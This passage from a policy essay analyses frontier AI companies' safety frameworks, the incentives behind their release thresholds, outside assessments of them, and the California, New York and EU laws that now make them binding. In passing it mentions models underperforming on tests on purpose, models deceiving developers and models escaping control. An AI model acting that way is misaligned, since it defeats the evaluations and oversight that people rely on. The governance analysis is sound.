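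Her main example shows that these judgements begin early in the work. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, or none, and after two years examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. One of these re-readings, sponsored by industry, helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. The slides were hard to classify, which left even an honest specialist a lot of latitude, so the industry's reading was not necessarily wrong. Staff at an AI company have similar latitude when they decide whether a half-correct answer about a pathogen counts as meaningful help.

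Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid accepting or rejecting hypotheses by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to someone else, because reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct. Douglas agrees, and adds that scientists often can't calculate the uncertainty. Epidemiologists, for instance, rely on death certificates, although nobody knows precisely how often these are wrong about rare diseases.

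This reply seems right but incomplete, because a scientist who reports "about 3%, possibly 10%" still leaves most of the decision to others. Which side is right hardly matters for company frameworks. If experts can stick to probabilities, companies should publish theirs and let someone else set the limit. Otherwise, a company's values affect its tests as well as its thresholds.

Part of Douglas's argument supports the defenders. She thinks it would be disastrous to leave the interpretation of scientific data to people with far less expertise, and she doubts that handing the ethical side of research to outside overseers would do more good than harm. She would rather have scientists discuss their value judgements openly. For AI, that would leave the testing with the companies but oblige them to say which errors they tried hardest to avoid, and why.

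### Why a company's answer may be too lenient

A company and the public can disagree widely about when to delay a model's release, even when they agree on all the evidence. In an invented example, a company has finished a model and isn't sure whether it is dangerous. Delaying the release to add protections would remove the danger and cost the company $1 billion. Releasing a dangerous model would cost society $100 billion, including $2 billion that the company would bear through lawsuits and lost customers. The chance that the model is dangerous is *p*.

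Society does better with a delay when the expected harm is greater than the cost of waiting:

*p* × $100 billion > $1 billion, so *p* > 1%

The company, if it considers only its own money, does better with a delay when:

*p* × $2 billion > $1 billion, so *p* > 50%

Between 1% and 50%, the company gains by releasing a model that society would want it to hold back. At 10%, release leaves the company $800 million better off on average and society as a whole $9 billion worse off.

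On the same figures, one hundred delays cost $100 billion, so society breaks even if one of them prevents a disaster and the other ninety-nine are false alarms. The company breaks even only if one delay in two prevents a disaster. Two equally skilled and honest teams could therefore set very different warning scores for the same test, depending on whose losses they considered.

The company's limit is the cost of delay divided by its own share of the harm, so it falls as that share rises.

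| Company's share of the $100 billion harm | Chance of danger above which it would delay |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | 10% |
| $50 billion | 2% |
| $100 billion | 1% |

If courts made the company pay for half the damage, its limit would be 2%, close to society's. Concern for its reputation could have the same effect without a lawsuit, and defenders can reasonably argue that a company would expect to lose a great deal if its model helped to kill thousands of people. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, which is a lot for the largest technology firms and much less for a start-up.

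The example also leaves out some things that would help the company's case. If customers would lose $3 billion of benefits during the delay, waiting would cost society $4 billion in all, and society's limit would rise to 4%. If there were an even chance that a competitor's model would cause the same disaster anyway, the delay would prevent only half the expected harm, and the original 1% limit would rise to 2%. Google DeepMind's allowance for rivals' models uses this second kind of reasoning, which specialists call "marginal risk". One weakness is that every company can use its competitors as a reason to go ahead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the industry's use of marginal risk as widespread and inconsistent.

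Companies don't consider only their own money, and several of the leading AI companies have founders who worried about AI risk before they had anything to sell. Some critics think this makes little difference. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, which only large technology firms and a few investors can pay for. These funders expect a return, and can take their money elsewhere if a company holds back its models for reasons beyond its own legal exposure. The critics conclude that the companies that stay at the frontier will act like profit-maximisers, whatever their founders intended.

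Critics argue that policy staff can favour their company without being cynical. People who own shares in their employer and hope to influence it from inside may not propose rules that would hurt it. The critics conclude that a law modelled on a company framework starts from what the industry would like, and that legislators would do better to write one from scratch.

The claim that companies must maximise profit is probably too strong. The same critics accept that safety work often makes a better product, and Anthropic stayed at the frontier while paying for jailbreak defences that annoyed some customers. But the argument still holds if financial pressure merely pushes all five of the author's choices in the same direction. That pressure would matter most where the evidence is ambiguous and an honest person could decide either way, and outsiders would have trouble noticing it. Watchorn and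 Frederiksen of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia point out that when Google reworded its cyberattack threshold and changed the tests shortly before a release, nobody outside could tell a safer model from a reclassified one.

Defenders can fairly answer that no author is free of interests. Ball expects established professions and industries to pressure any AI regulator, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public from technology may expose the public to regulatory capture instead. Officials also have their own interests. In an invented example, an agency would suffer the equivalent of $10 billion in blame for a disaster but only $10 million in complaints about a delay. It would therefore hold back any model with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, a threshold ten times stricter than society should want.

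Replacing the companies as authors could replace one bias with the opposite one, which is a reason to be careful about who takes over. That risk doesn't make a 50% limit any more acceptable to the people who would bear the other $98 billion of harm.

### Confidence without numbers

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a draft from xAI, and found them vague about how much risk the companies accept. One might expect this vagueness if companies do have an incentive to accept more risk than the public would. The essay was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the three writers speak only for themselves.

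They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A sensible walker avoids the mines she can detect, gets better at detecting them, and allows for those she can't yet detect. The frameworks did best at avoiding detectable risks and largely neglected to allow for undetected ones. None stated how much risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place or described a process for estimating the remaining risk.

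Much of their criticism concerns wording. Google DeepMind, for example, promised protections for models "reaching" a critical level. Collman and colleagues insert "assessed as" before "reaching", because the company can act only on what its tests detect. A model that fails a test for an ability may still have it, particularly if the model can underperform on purpose.

Collman and colleagues also object to how Anthropic dealt with highly persuasive AI. The company wrote that it didn't understand this danger well enough to include it in its commitments. The same policy promised a compelling case that the company had not overlooked any substantial threat. They regard persuasion as an obvious counter-example, since a danger can be substantial even if nobody understands it.

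To fix this, they propose publishing numbers, even if these are guesses. A 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 2% or 0.2% chance, and an outsider can challenge a bad guess more easily than a reassuring sentence. They say NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would halt.

Collman and colleagues think the companies left the numbers out because an honest total would frighten investors and make politicians wonder whether to allow the work at all. They admit they can only guess at the mixture of honest mistakes, habit and motivated reasoning behind the gaps. Anyone can check that the gaps exist, but a university committee writing in the same year might have left some of them too, because it would have had no better way of estimating the risk. The three also consider disaster the most likely result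 of building superintelligence at the present level of understanding, so few frameworks that let development continue would satisfy them.

But they credit Anthropic with looking for early signs of dangerous abilities, Google DeepMind with addressing models that might deceive their developers, and OpenAI with acknowledging that unknown dangers exist. All three companies have since replaced the versions these critics reviewed. Judging by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of the industry still lacks explicit risk limits.

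### How technical language may add trust

AI companies share several terms with older branches of engineering, including "standard". Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse the companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the terms but loosen the definitions. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and their paper is mostly about military uses of AI.

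Their clearest example is the safety case. In conventional engineering, a safety case covers a particular use in a particular environment, and the safety target is set beforehand, outside the safety case. At the most demanding of four common levels, for instance, a protective function may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that they examined reverses this order, with a "robustness target set based on a safety case". If the people arguing that a model is safe enough also set the target, their argument can hardly fail.

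Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should only measure the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide whether to accept it. Yet Starr worked for a company trying to sell nuclear power, so his career also gives some support to defenders of company expertise. A person with a commercial interest can propose good methods, provided that others decide whether and how to use them.

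Khlaaf and Myers West write that the borrowed vocabulary can mislead people responsible for managing risk into approving systems with only "a veneer of safety". In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) uses the same phrase to describe what exploitative AI may gain from the safety label. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) treat companies' evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques as both technical work and tools of legal influence.

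This is plausible, but it is mostly argument about how language could affect readers. A direct test would show people the same commitments under two titles, "company policy" and "safety standard", and ask how safe they thought the model was. Defenders can also point out that the companies put their names on these documents, and that specialists have not accepted them uncritically. Writers at MIRI and AI Now criticized them line by line. Busy legislators and customers are more likely to be impressed, so it would help to know how officials encounter the companies' ideas.

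### What policy experts have observed

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews that Wei conducted in January and February 2024 with people who work on AI policy. They were congressional staff, academics, and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, and most were American. The researchers did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI.

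| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Drawing research towards company interests through money, computing power or posts |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or publicising favourable ones |
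| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and admired executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing coverage through sponsorship and personal ties |

Interviewees worried that company policies such as Anthropic's were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military over statistics the military itself produces. The same person suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more. These remarks support the claim about technical language better than an analysis of the language can, because they come from people who have seen companies use these arguments.

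Even so, most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had, and add that self-regulation can often be beneficial. Their sample was small and not random, and prompting interviewees with a list may have raised the counts. The counts also measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how far it changed any policy. At the time, no American state had passed a law requiring frontier frameworks.

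### Whether the concept itself is captured

If officials and the public have adopted the companies' understanding of safety, we should expect public policy to leave out the same dangers and remedies that company frameworks do.

The frameworks leave out a lot. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They find that people often treat bias, privacy, misinformation and the concentration of private power as marginal to it. *Brainrot* (2026) adds addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to machines.

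The companies do consider harms other than catastrophes. *Brainrot* also reports a keyword search of leading developers' technical documents from 2022 to 2025, which found discrimination and hate speech among their main safety concerns throughout. But a bad result on a hate-speech test doesn't trigger the framework's promise to add safeguards or delay.

This division suits the companies financially, because making a product less addictive could reduce revenue every day, while a catastrophic threshold costs little until a model comes near it. Defenders can answer that a standard can specialise without being captured by the industry. A fire code doesn't cover food poisoning, for example, and nobody thinks restaurants limited it to fire to avoid hygiene inspections. This answer works as long as somebody else is covering the other dangers.

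The frameworks' remedies are also narrow. They concentrate on safeguards, security and delay, and offer little for compensating victims or letting the public decide where to use AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that technical standards for products can never be sufficient, because many harms arise from the way people and institutions use a system. Khlaaf and Myers West likewise want evaluators to judge AI in a specific use, as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design. But some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies were lobbying for rules on uses rather than rules on general-purpose models. It is therefore not obvious which approach favours the industry, since a developer may well prefer whichever one puts the duties on somebody else.

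Officials in some places have followed the companies' approach to safety. Khlaaf and Myers West report that an American defence task force and Britain's AI Security Institute both adopted capability evaluations instead of traditional safety engineering. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that successive drafts of a European code of practice written with industry participation grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional. But the European AI Act itself lists fundamental rights, democracy and the environment among the things it protects, and American discrimination law still applies to employers who use AI. The companies' narrower idea of safety has much more influence on rules written specifically for frontier models than on the rest of the law.

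Birhane and colleagues also looked for capture in 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to "ethics washing". The most common justification, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Both are arguments against regulation in general and don't depend on any special meaning of "safety". News reports may be a poor place to look for a gradual change in a word's meaning. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two annotators initially chose identical mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The researchers say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

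The history of the idea also counts against the charge. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the concern with catastrophe to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, well before any company had a framework, and METR, a non-profit, proposed the frameworks themselves. But companies were involved early. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that turned the philosophers' worries into a technical programme, had authors at Google and OpenAI, and its lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. Company researchers and their non-profit critics developed much of this vocabulary together, as one would expect under either Kwak's cultural capture or honest agreement.

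Critics also disagree about what the concept would look like if the companies had not captured it. Khlaaf and Myers West think speculation about existential risk has displaced proper safety engineering, while Collman and colleagues think the companies badly understate that risk. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Without some agreement about what the public interest requires, nobody can show that the companies have moved the concept away from it. The objection that the companies choose the list of dangers by themselves is easier to defend, because people who would write very different lists can all raise it.

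## What binds a company to its own framework, in the text and in law

Defenders and critics have both treated a framework as a constraint on the company that wrote it. Both arguments are weak if the company can do more or less as it pleases and still keep its word. How much freedom it has depends on the framework's wording and, since the start of 2026, on what the law adds.

### How firm the wording is

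The most detailed reading of the texts comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (reducing them with safeguards), and governing the whole process. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its text never mentioned the matter, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary commitment, with firm wording such as "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider".

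Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best clause on each criterion from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%.

The defence that the science is young explains some of these low scores better than others. In risk analysis, the best clauses together would score only 39%, against a median of 17%, so quite possibly nobody yet knows how to do this part well. In governance, the best clauses together would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and an AI company could copy them without any new science. Yet eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, seven scored zero for internal audit, and all 12 scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside testers report.

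Stelling and colleagues found vague commitments throughout. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could check. Most companies said they "may consider" a pause, or would pause "as appropriate". On the danger of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do, and the median score for safeguards was 6%.

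Some of the wording had also become looser. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework illustrated its threshold for AI-driven research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress. The next version mentioned only "historical rates". The earlier version also named three internal councils that might review a safety case, which the later one replaced with the "appropriate governance function". xAI's framework first committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately of certain threats, and later said only that it "may" do so. Neither company gave a clear reason for these changes. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause was arguably a bigger change, but Anthropic explained it at length, so outsiders could argue with its reasoning.

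The scores measure companies' documents rather than their safety, so a careless company that promises a lot in writing can outscore a careful one that publishes little. A company can also earn credit for defining a threshold that is far too high, because the scores record only whether a commitment is present. The benchmark is demanding by design. Three of the study's six authors helped write the paper it comes from, and SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati technology company, write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score of 34% is for its policy as it stood in May 2025, several versions ago.

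Stelling and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between two purposes a framework might serve: helping a company learn to manage risk, and letting outsiders hold it to account. Flexible wording may be sensible for the first but defeats the second. They conclude that the current texts are better suited to helping companies learn, which fits Karnofsky's account of what the policies were for. But legislators have since given the frameworks the purpose of holding companies to account.

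A more recent assessment reaches similar conclusions, though it isn't fully independent of SaferAI's. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a panel of seven academics and policy experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for the frameworks category, but panel members could weight the indicators as they liked.

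| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 texts | Future of Life Institute grade for frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The other four companies had not published a framework. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still received a D-, partly for having dedicated safety teams, and DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

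Reviewers praised Anthropic's text for its detail, including its definitions and threat models. They objected that thresholds were rarely quantitative, that OpenAI's leaders could override the company's safety advisory group, and that Google DeepMind had not made clear who makes decisions. They worried most about whether the promises would last. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises too. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves.

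Neither assessment can show whether companies keep their promises. The nearest thing to a systematic test covers earlier promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence that each of 16 companies had met them. It counts only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

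The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only that July, scored lowest, with 13%. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The 11 companies may have guarded their models without saying so, and some of them hardly develop models at all. A company may have good reasons to keep its defenses against theft secret, and with one exception, the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence. But Wang and colleagues establish that nobody had set up a way to check. The White House announced the promises but created no mechanism to monitor them, and the public couldn't tell a company that had kept its word from one that had done nothing.

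The signatories had said they intended to follow the White House commitments until regulations on the same matters came into force. Regulations are now in force for some of those matters.

### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have each made the previously voluntary framework mandatory. The table sets out the main terms.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
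|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What it must contain | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten topics | Assessment of four named dangers and any others found, measurable risk tiers, safeguards, security and responsibilities |
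| Who checks | No agency approves it; the attorney general can sue | The attorney general can sue; a new state office receives reports and can make rules | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What counts as a breach | Failing to publish or report, misleading the public, or not following one's own framework | The same | Breaking the duties in the Act, or refusing the Commission information or access |
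| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write a framework, put it into practice, comply with it and publish it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company defines its thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased models and how it manages risks from using models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

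The law requires a developer to address each topic but doesn't set a standard for the content. The thresholds, for instance, are those "used by the large frontier developer". A company could set a reckless threshold, such as treating a model as dangerous only once the model can design, build and release a biological weapon unaided, and still meet the requirement to describe how it defines one. The section on frameworks sets no minimum level of protection and doesn't assign any agency to approve the text.

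The legislature did define catastrophic risk itself, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with CBRN weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths.

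The legislature also addressed the argument that a danger doesn't count if people can get the same help elsewhere. Its definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". The exception therefore covers information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. Google DeepMind's allowance for rivals' models relies on the kind of comparison that the legislature did not accept here.

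The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework. Proving that a company failed to take "appropriate" measures is much harder than identifying a missed deadline.

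The law may have more effect through a company's own staff. It protects covered employees who report to the attorney general or a federal authority when they have reasonable cause to think their employer has broken the law. Since a large developer must comply with its framework, an engineer who sees colleagues skip a promised test can now report a suspected breach of state law, whereas she could have reported only a breach of company policy when the frameworks were voluntary.

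An earlier version of California's bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own protocols, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The enacted section on frameworks requires developers only to describe how they use third parties. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists other changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, an exemption for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections. All of these changes favour the companies. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that isn't yet evidence of capture, because the list doesn't show who asked for the changes or whether they left the public worse off.

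New York's bill was weakened more in a similar process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court could have applied that test regardless of the company's framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought the law closer to California's, and she signed them in March 2026.

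As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the ban and relies mainly on the company's own framework. The Act expressly makes it a violation for a large developer to fail to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". Hochul had a point about specificity, since developers and courts would have struggled to say in advance which risks were unreasonable. But the amendments left each company to supply the details itself, rather than replacing the vague public test with a precise one.

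New York is nonetheless stricter than California. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require summaries of the risks from internal use every three months unless the company has another reasonable schedule, but New York must agree to that schedule. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of supervision. Most importantly, the Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules, a feature that both Davis Wright Tremaine and the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlight. Only the attorney general, not private citizens, can sue under the Act.

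In the EU, the law sets the duties, and a company's framework is a way to meet them. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from industry and other groups. Those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

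The code's Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four dangers (CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to run a process for finding others. For each danger, a company describes tiers of risk in measurable terms, explains why the risk is acceptable at a given tier, and commits not to go ahead with a model whose risk it finds unacceptable. The company sends its full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, and publishes a summary where necessary.

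European companies still choose their own tiers, just as Californian ones choose their own thresholds, but the regulators differ in what they may do about a poor choice. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, tell a provider to add safeguards and, as a last resort, restrict the model or take it off the market. A provider can't defend itself simply by showing that it followed its own framework, because the Act itself imposes the duty to reduce systemic risk.

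### Why companies now keep two documents

When breaking a promise can lead to a lawsuit, a company has reason to choose carefully which promises the law will cover. Anthropic and OpenAI have each done this by writing a second document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under Californian law and as the public summary of the one it submits under the European code. The older documents, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, remain voluntary.

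OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons shows the effect most clearly. A model reaches the Preparedness Framework's first biological threshold, "High", if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The compliance document defines its "Tier 2" in practically the same way, so the threshold itself is no weaker in the document written for the law.

The two documents differ on what OpenAI must do at the threshold. The Preparedness Framework requires a model with High capability to have safeguards that meet the company's "High standard" before release. The compliance document specifies no particular safeguard for Tier 2. In it, OpenAI commits to apply "appropriate safety mitigations" and not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI says it judges acceptability by reviewing the tiers, with suitable safety margins, but it gives no figure for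 how much risk is acceptable.

The two documents differ more at the next level, where a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent or could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat by itself. The voluntary document calls this level "Critical" and commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The compliance document calls the same abilities "Tier 3" but doesn't include that commitment. Its closest statement is that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable.

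| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Novice could create a known biological threat | "High": safeguards must meet a named standard before release | "Tier 2": "appropriate" safeguards; no release if remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Expert could create a dangerous new agent | "Critical": halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | "Tier 3": the same general rule, with no explicit halt |
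| A rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | No provision |

Critics can reasonably conclude that companies bind themselves to the thinner text. If-then commitments were supposed to be the core of a framework, but OpenAI's clearest examples are in the document it does not present as its legal framework. Stelling and colleagues made a similar judgement about Anthropic when they chose to rate its Responsible Scaling Policy over its other document because it was "more comprehensive". The missing escape clause doesn't change this much, because a company that has promised only "appropriate" safeguards has little need for a clause that allows it to relax them.

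But the compliance document is broader than the voluntary one in some respects. It restores persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework, as "harmful manipulation", because the European code requires signatories to assess it. It also restores radiological and nuclear weapons, and sets a much lower bar for catastrophe, at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The legislators' list of dangers has therefore changed what a company must write about, but the practical effect is smaller than it looks. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and thinks monitoring after release will usually work better than testing beforehand. Above the lowest tier, its tables for CBRN weapons describe only biological and chemical abilities.

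The companies give sensible reasons for keeping two documents. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, may go beyond the law, and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. Anthropic likewise said its older policy would continue to express what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

A company could also have a legal reason to keep its voluntary text separate from the enforceable one, whether or not this motivated either company. If ambitious commitments could lead to fines, its lawyers would delete them. A company forced to keep a single document might well have kept the cautious one, and the public would have lost the commitment to halt development. On this view, companies can use the voluntary text to try out promises before they become compulsory, much as Karnofsky and Hubinger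 intended. That works only if the promises are eventually added to the enforceable text. So far OpenAI has added its definitions but not the most demanding consequences.

The law may also cover the voluntary documents to some extent. California defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Preparedness Framework quite well. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and its compliance text refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on who decides on a release. An attorney general could argue that the company must comply with both. OpenAI would answer that the law requires only one framework and that it has specified which one. OpenAI's reading seems more natural, though the other is possible.

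A second route that looks more promising is California's ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, which isn't limited to statements in the official framework. If a company's voluntary policy said it tests every new model for a certain danger, but it had quietly stopped doing so, it could be violating the ban. The ban would apply much more easily to false descriptions of what a company does now than to broken promises, because the company may have meant a promise when it made it.

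In Europe, outsiders can't fully judge how little the binding text requires. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the document it gives the AI Office, and the full version might contain the safeguards and halting conditions that the summary lacks. Regulators would then know how much OpenAI has promised, but researchers, journalists and rival companies would not.

### What the law leaves with the author

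Legal backing should make a company keep more of its promises, but the size of the effect depends on the penalty. Take the invented company from the previous section, which would lose $1 billion by delaying a model, would bear $2 billion of any disaster, and so delayed only when the chance of danger, *p*, was above 50%. Suppose that releasing the model would now break a clear promise in its framework, and that California would certainly fine it the maximum for one violation. The company does better with a delay when:

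*p* × $2 billion + $1 million > $1 billion, so *p* > 49.95%

The fine has moved the company's limit by a twentieth of a percentage point. If the company had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion and faced the maximum European fine of 3%, or $600 million, the result would be very different:

*p* × $2 billion + $600 million > $1 billion, so *p* > 20%

That is still far from the 1% that society would want in the example, but a board would notice the change. The calculation leaves out some things that would strengthen the American laws. A state might count several violations in one release, and a company that is publicly sued could lose customers, staff and the goodwill of other regulators. The calculation also assumes that the authorities would find out about a violation and win their case. Both kinds of law would be weaker without that assumption.

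In California and New York, a company can be fined for not following its framework only if it has broken a promise, and the company decides how clear that promise is. Even a much larger fine wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models after equally poor testing. One had written that it would run a named test and hold the model back above a given score. The other had written that it would evaluate its models as appropriate. The first has broken the law and the second very likely hasn't, although both put the public in the same danger. Fining the first gives other developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

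A company can also amend its framework instead of violating it. California requires companies to justify a material change within 30 days, which would have helped with the unexplained edits that Stelling and colleagues found, but nobody has to accept the justification. A company can amend an inconvenient threshold the week before a launch, launch the model, and explain the change afterwards, and it has probably complied if the explanation is honest.

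The American laws take away part of one of the five choices a company makes when it writes its own framework, and put conditions on another. They specify which catastrophes a framework must address and require the company to explain its changes. The company still decides where the threshold lies, how to measure it, and who within the company determines whether a model has reached it. The European system also lets the company draft those decisions first, but it requires measurable tiers and lets a public authority find the result inadequate. How effective that power is will depend on whether the AI Office has the staff to challenge a company's science, the same difficulty Ball raised about any regulator.

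The American laws arguably make company-written standards harder to replace. Both statutes record that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", and both require companies to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice. Where no detailed public standard exists, only industry practice remains, so each company's benchmark is largely what its competitors do. The California Legislature also barred cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A company that used to say it followed its own policy can now say it complies with the law, which will reassure more people even if the underlying threshold is the same.

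The opposing argument is that a duty to publish and obey a framework gives the state a basis for further regulation. Large developers covered by these laws can no longer withdraw their frameworks at will, as any company could before 2026. Regulators will receive new incident reports and risk summaries, which should reduce the companies' advantage in knowledge. From 2028, New York's new office must publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the Act.

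On balance, California's law keeps companies from staying silent about their safety frameworks and from some kinds of dishonesty, but it leaves them most of their power over what the frameworks say. I would not call that entrenchment yet, because the law doesn't stop the state from adding minimum requirements later.

 

New York is better placed than California to require specific thresholds, since its Act requires frameworks to describe the company's methods "in detail" and its new office can make rules. If the office makes rules on how specific a threshold must be, companies will lose some of their freedom to write promises too vague to break. If it accepts whatever they file, New York's law will work much like California's, but with somewhat larger fines.

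## What companies did when their frameworks became costly

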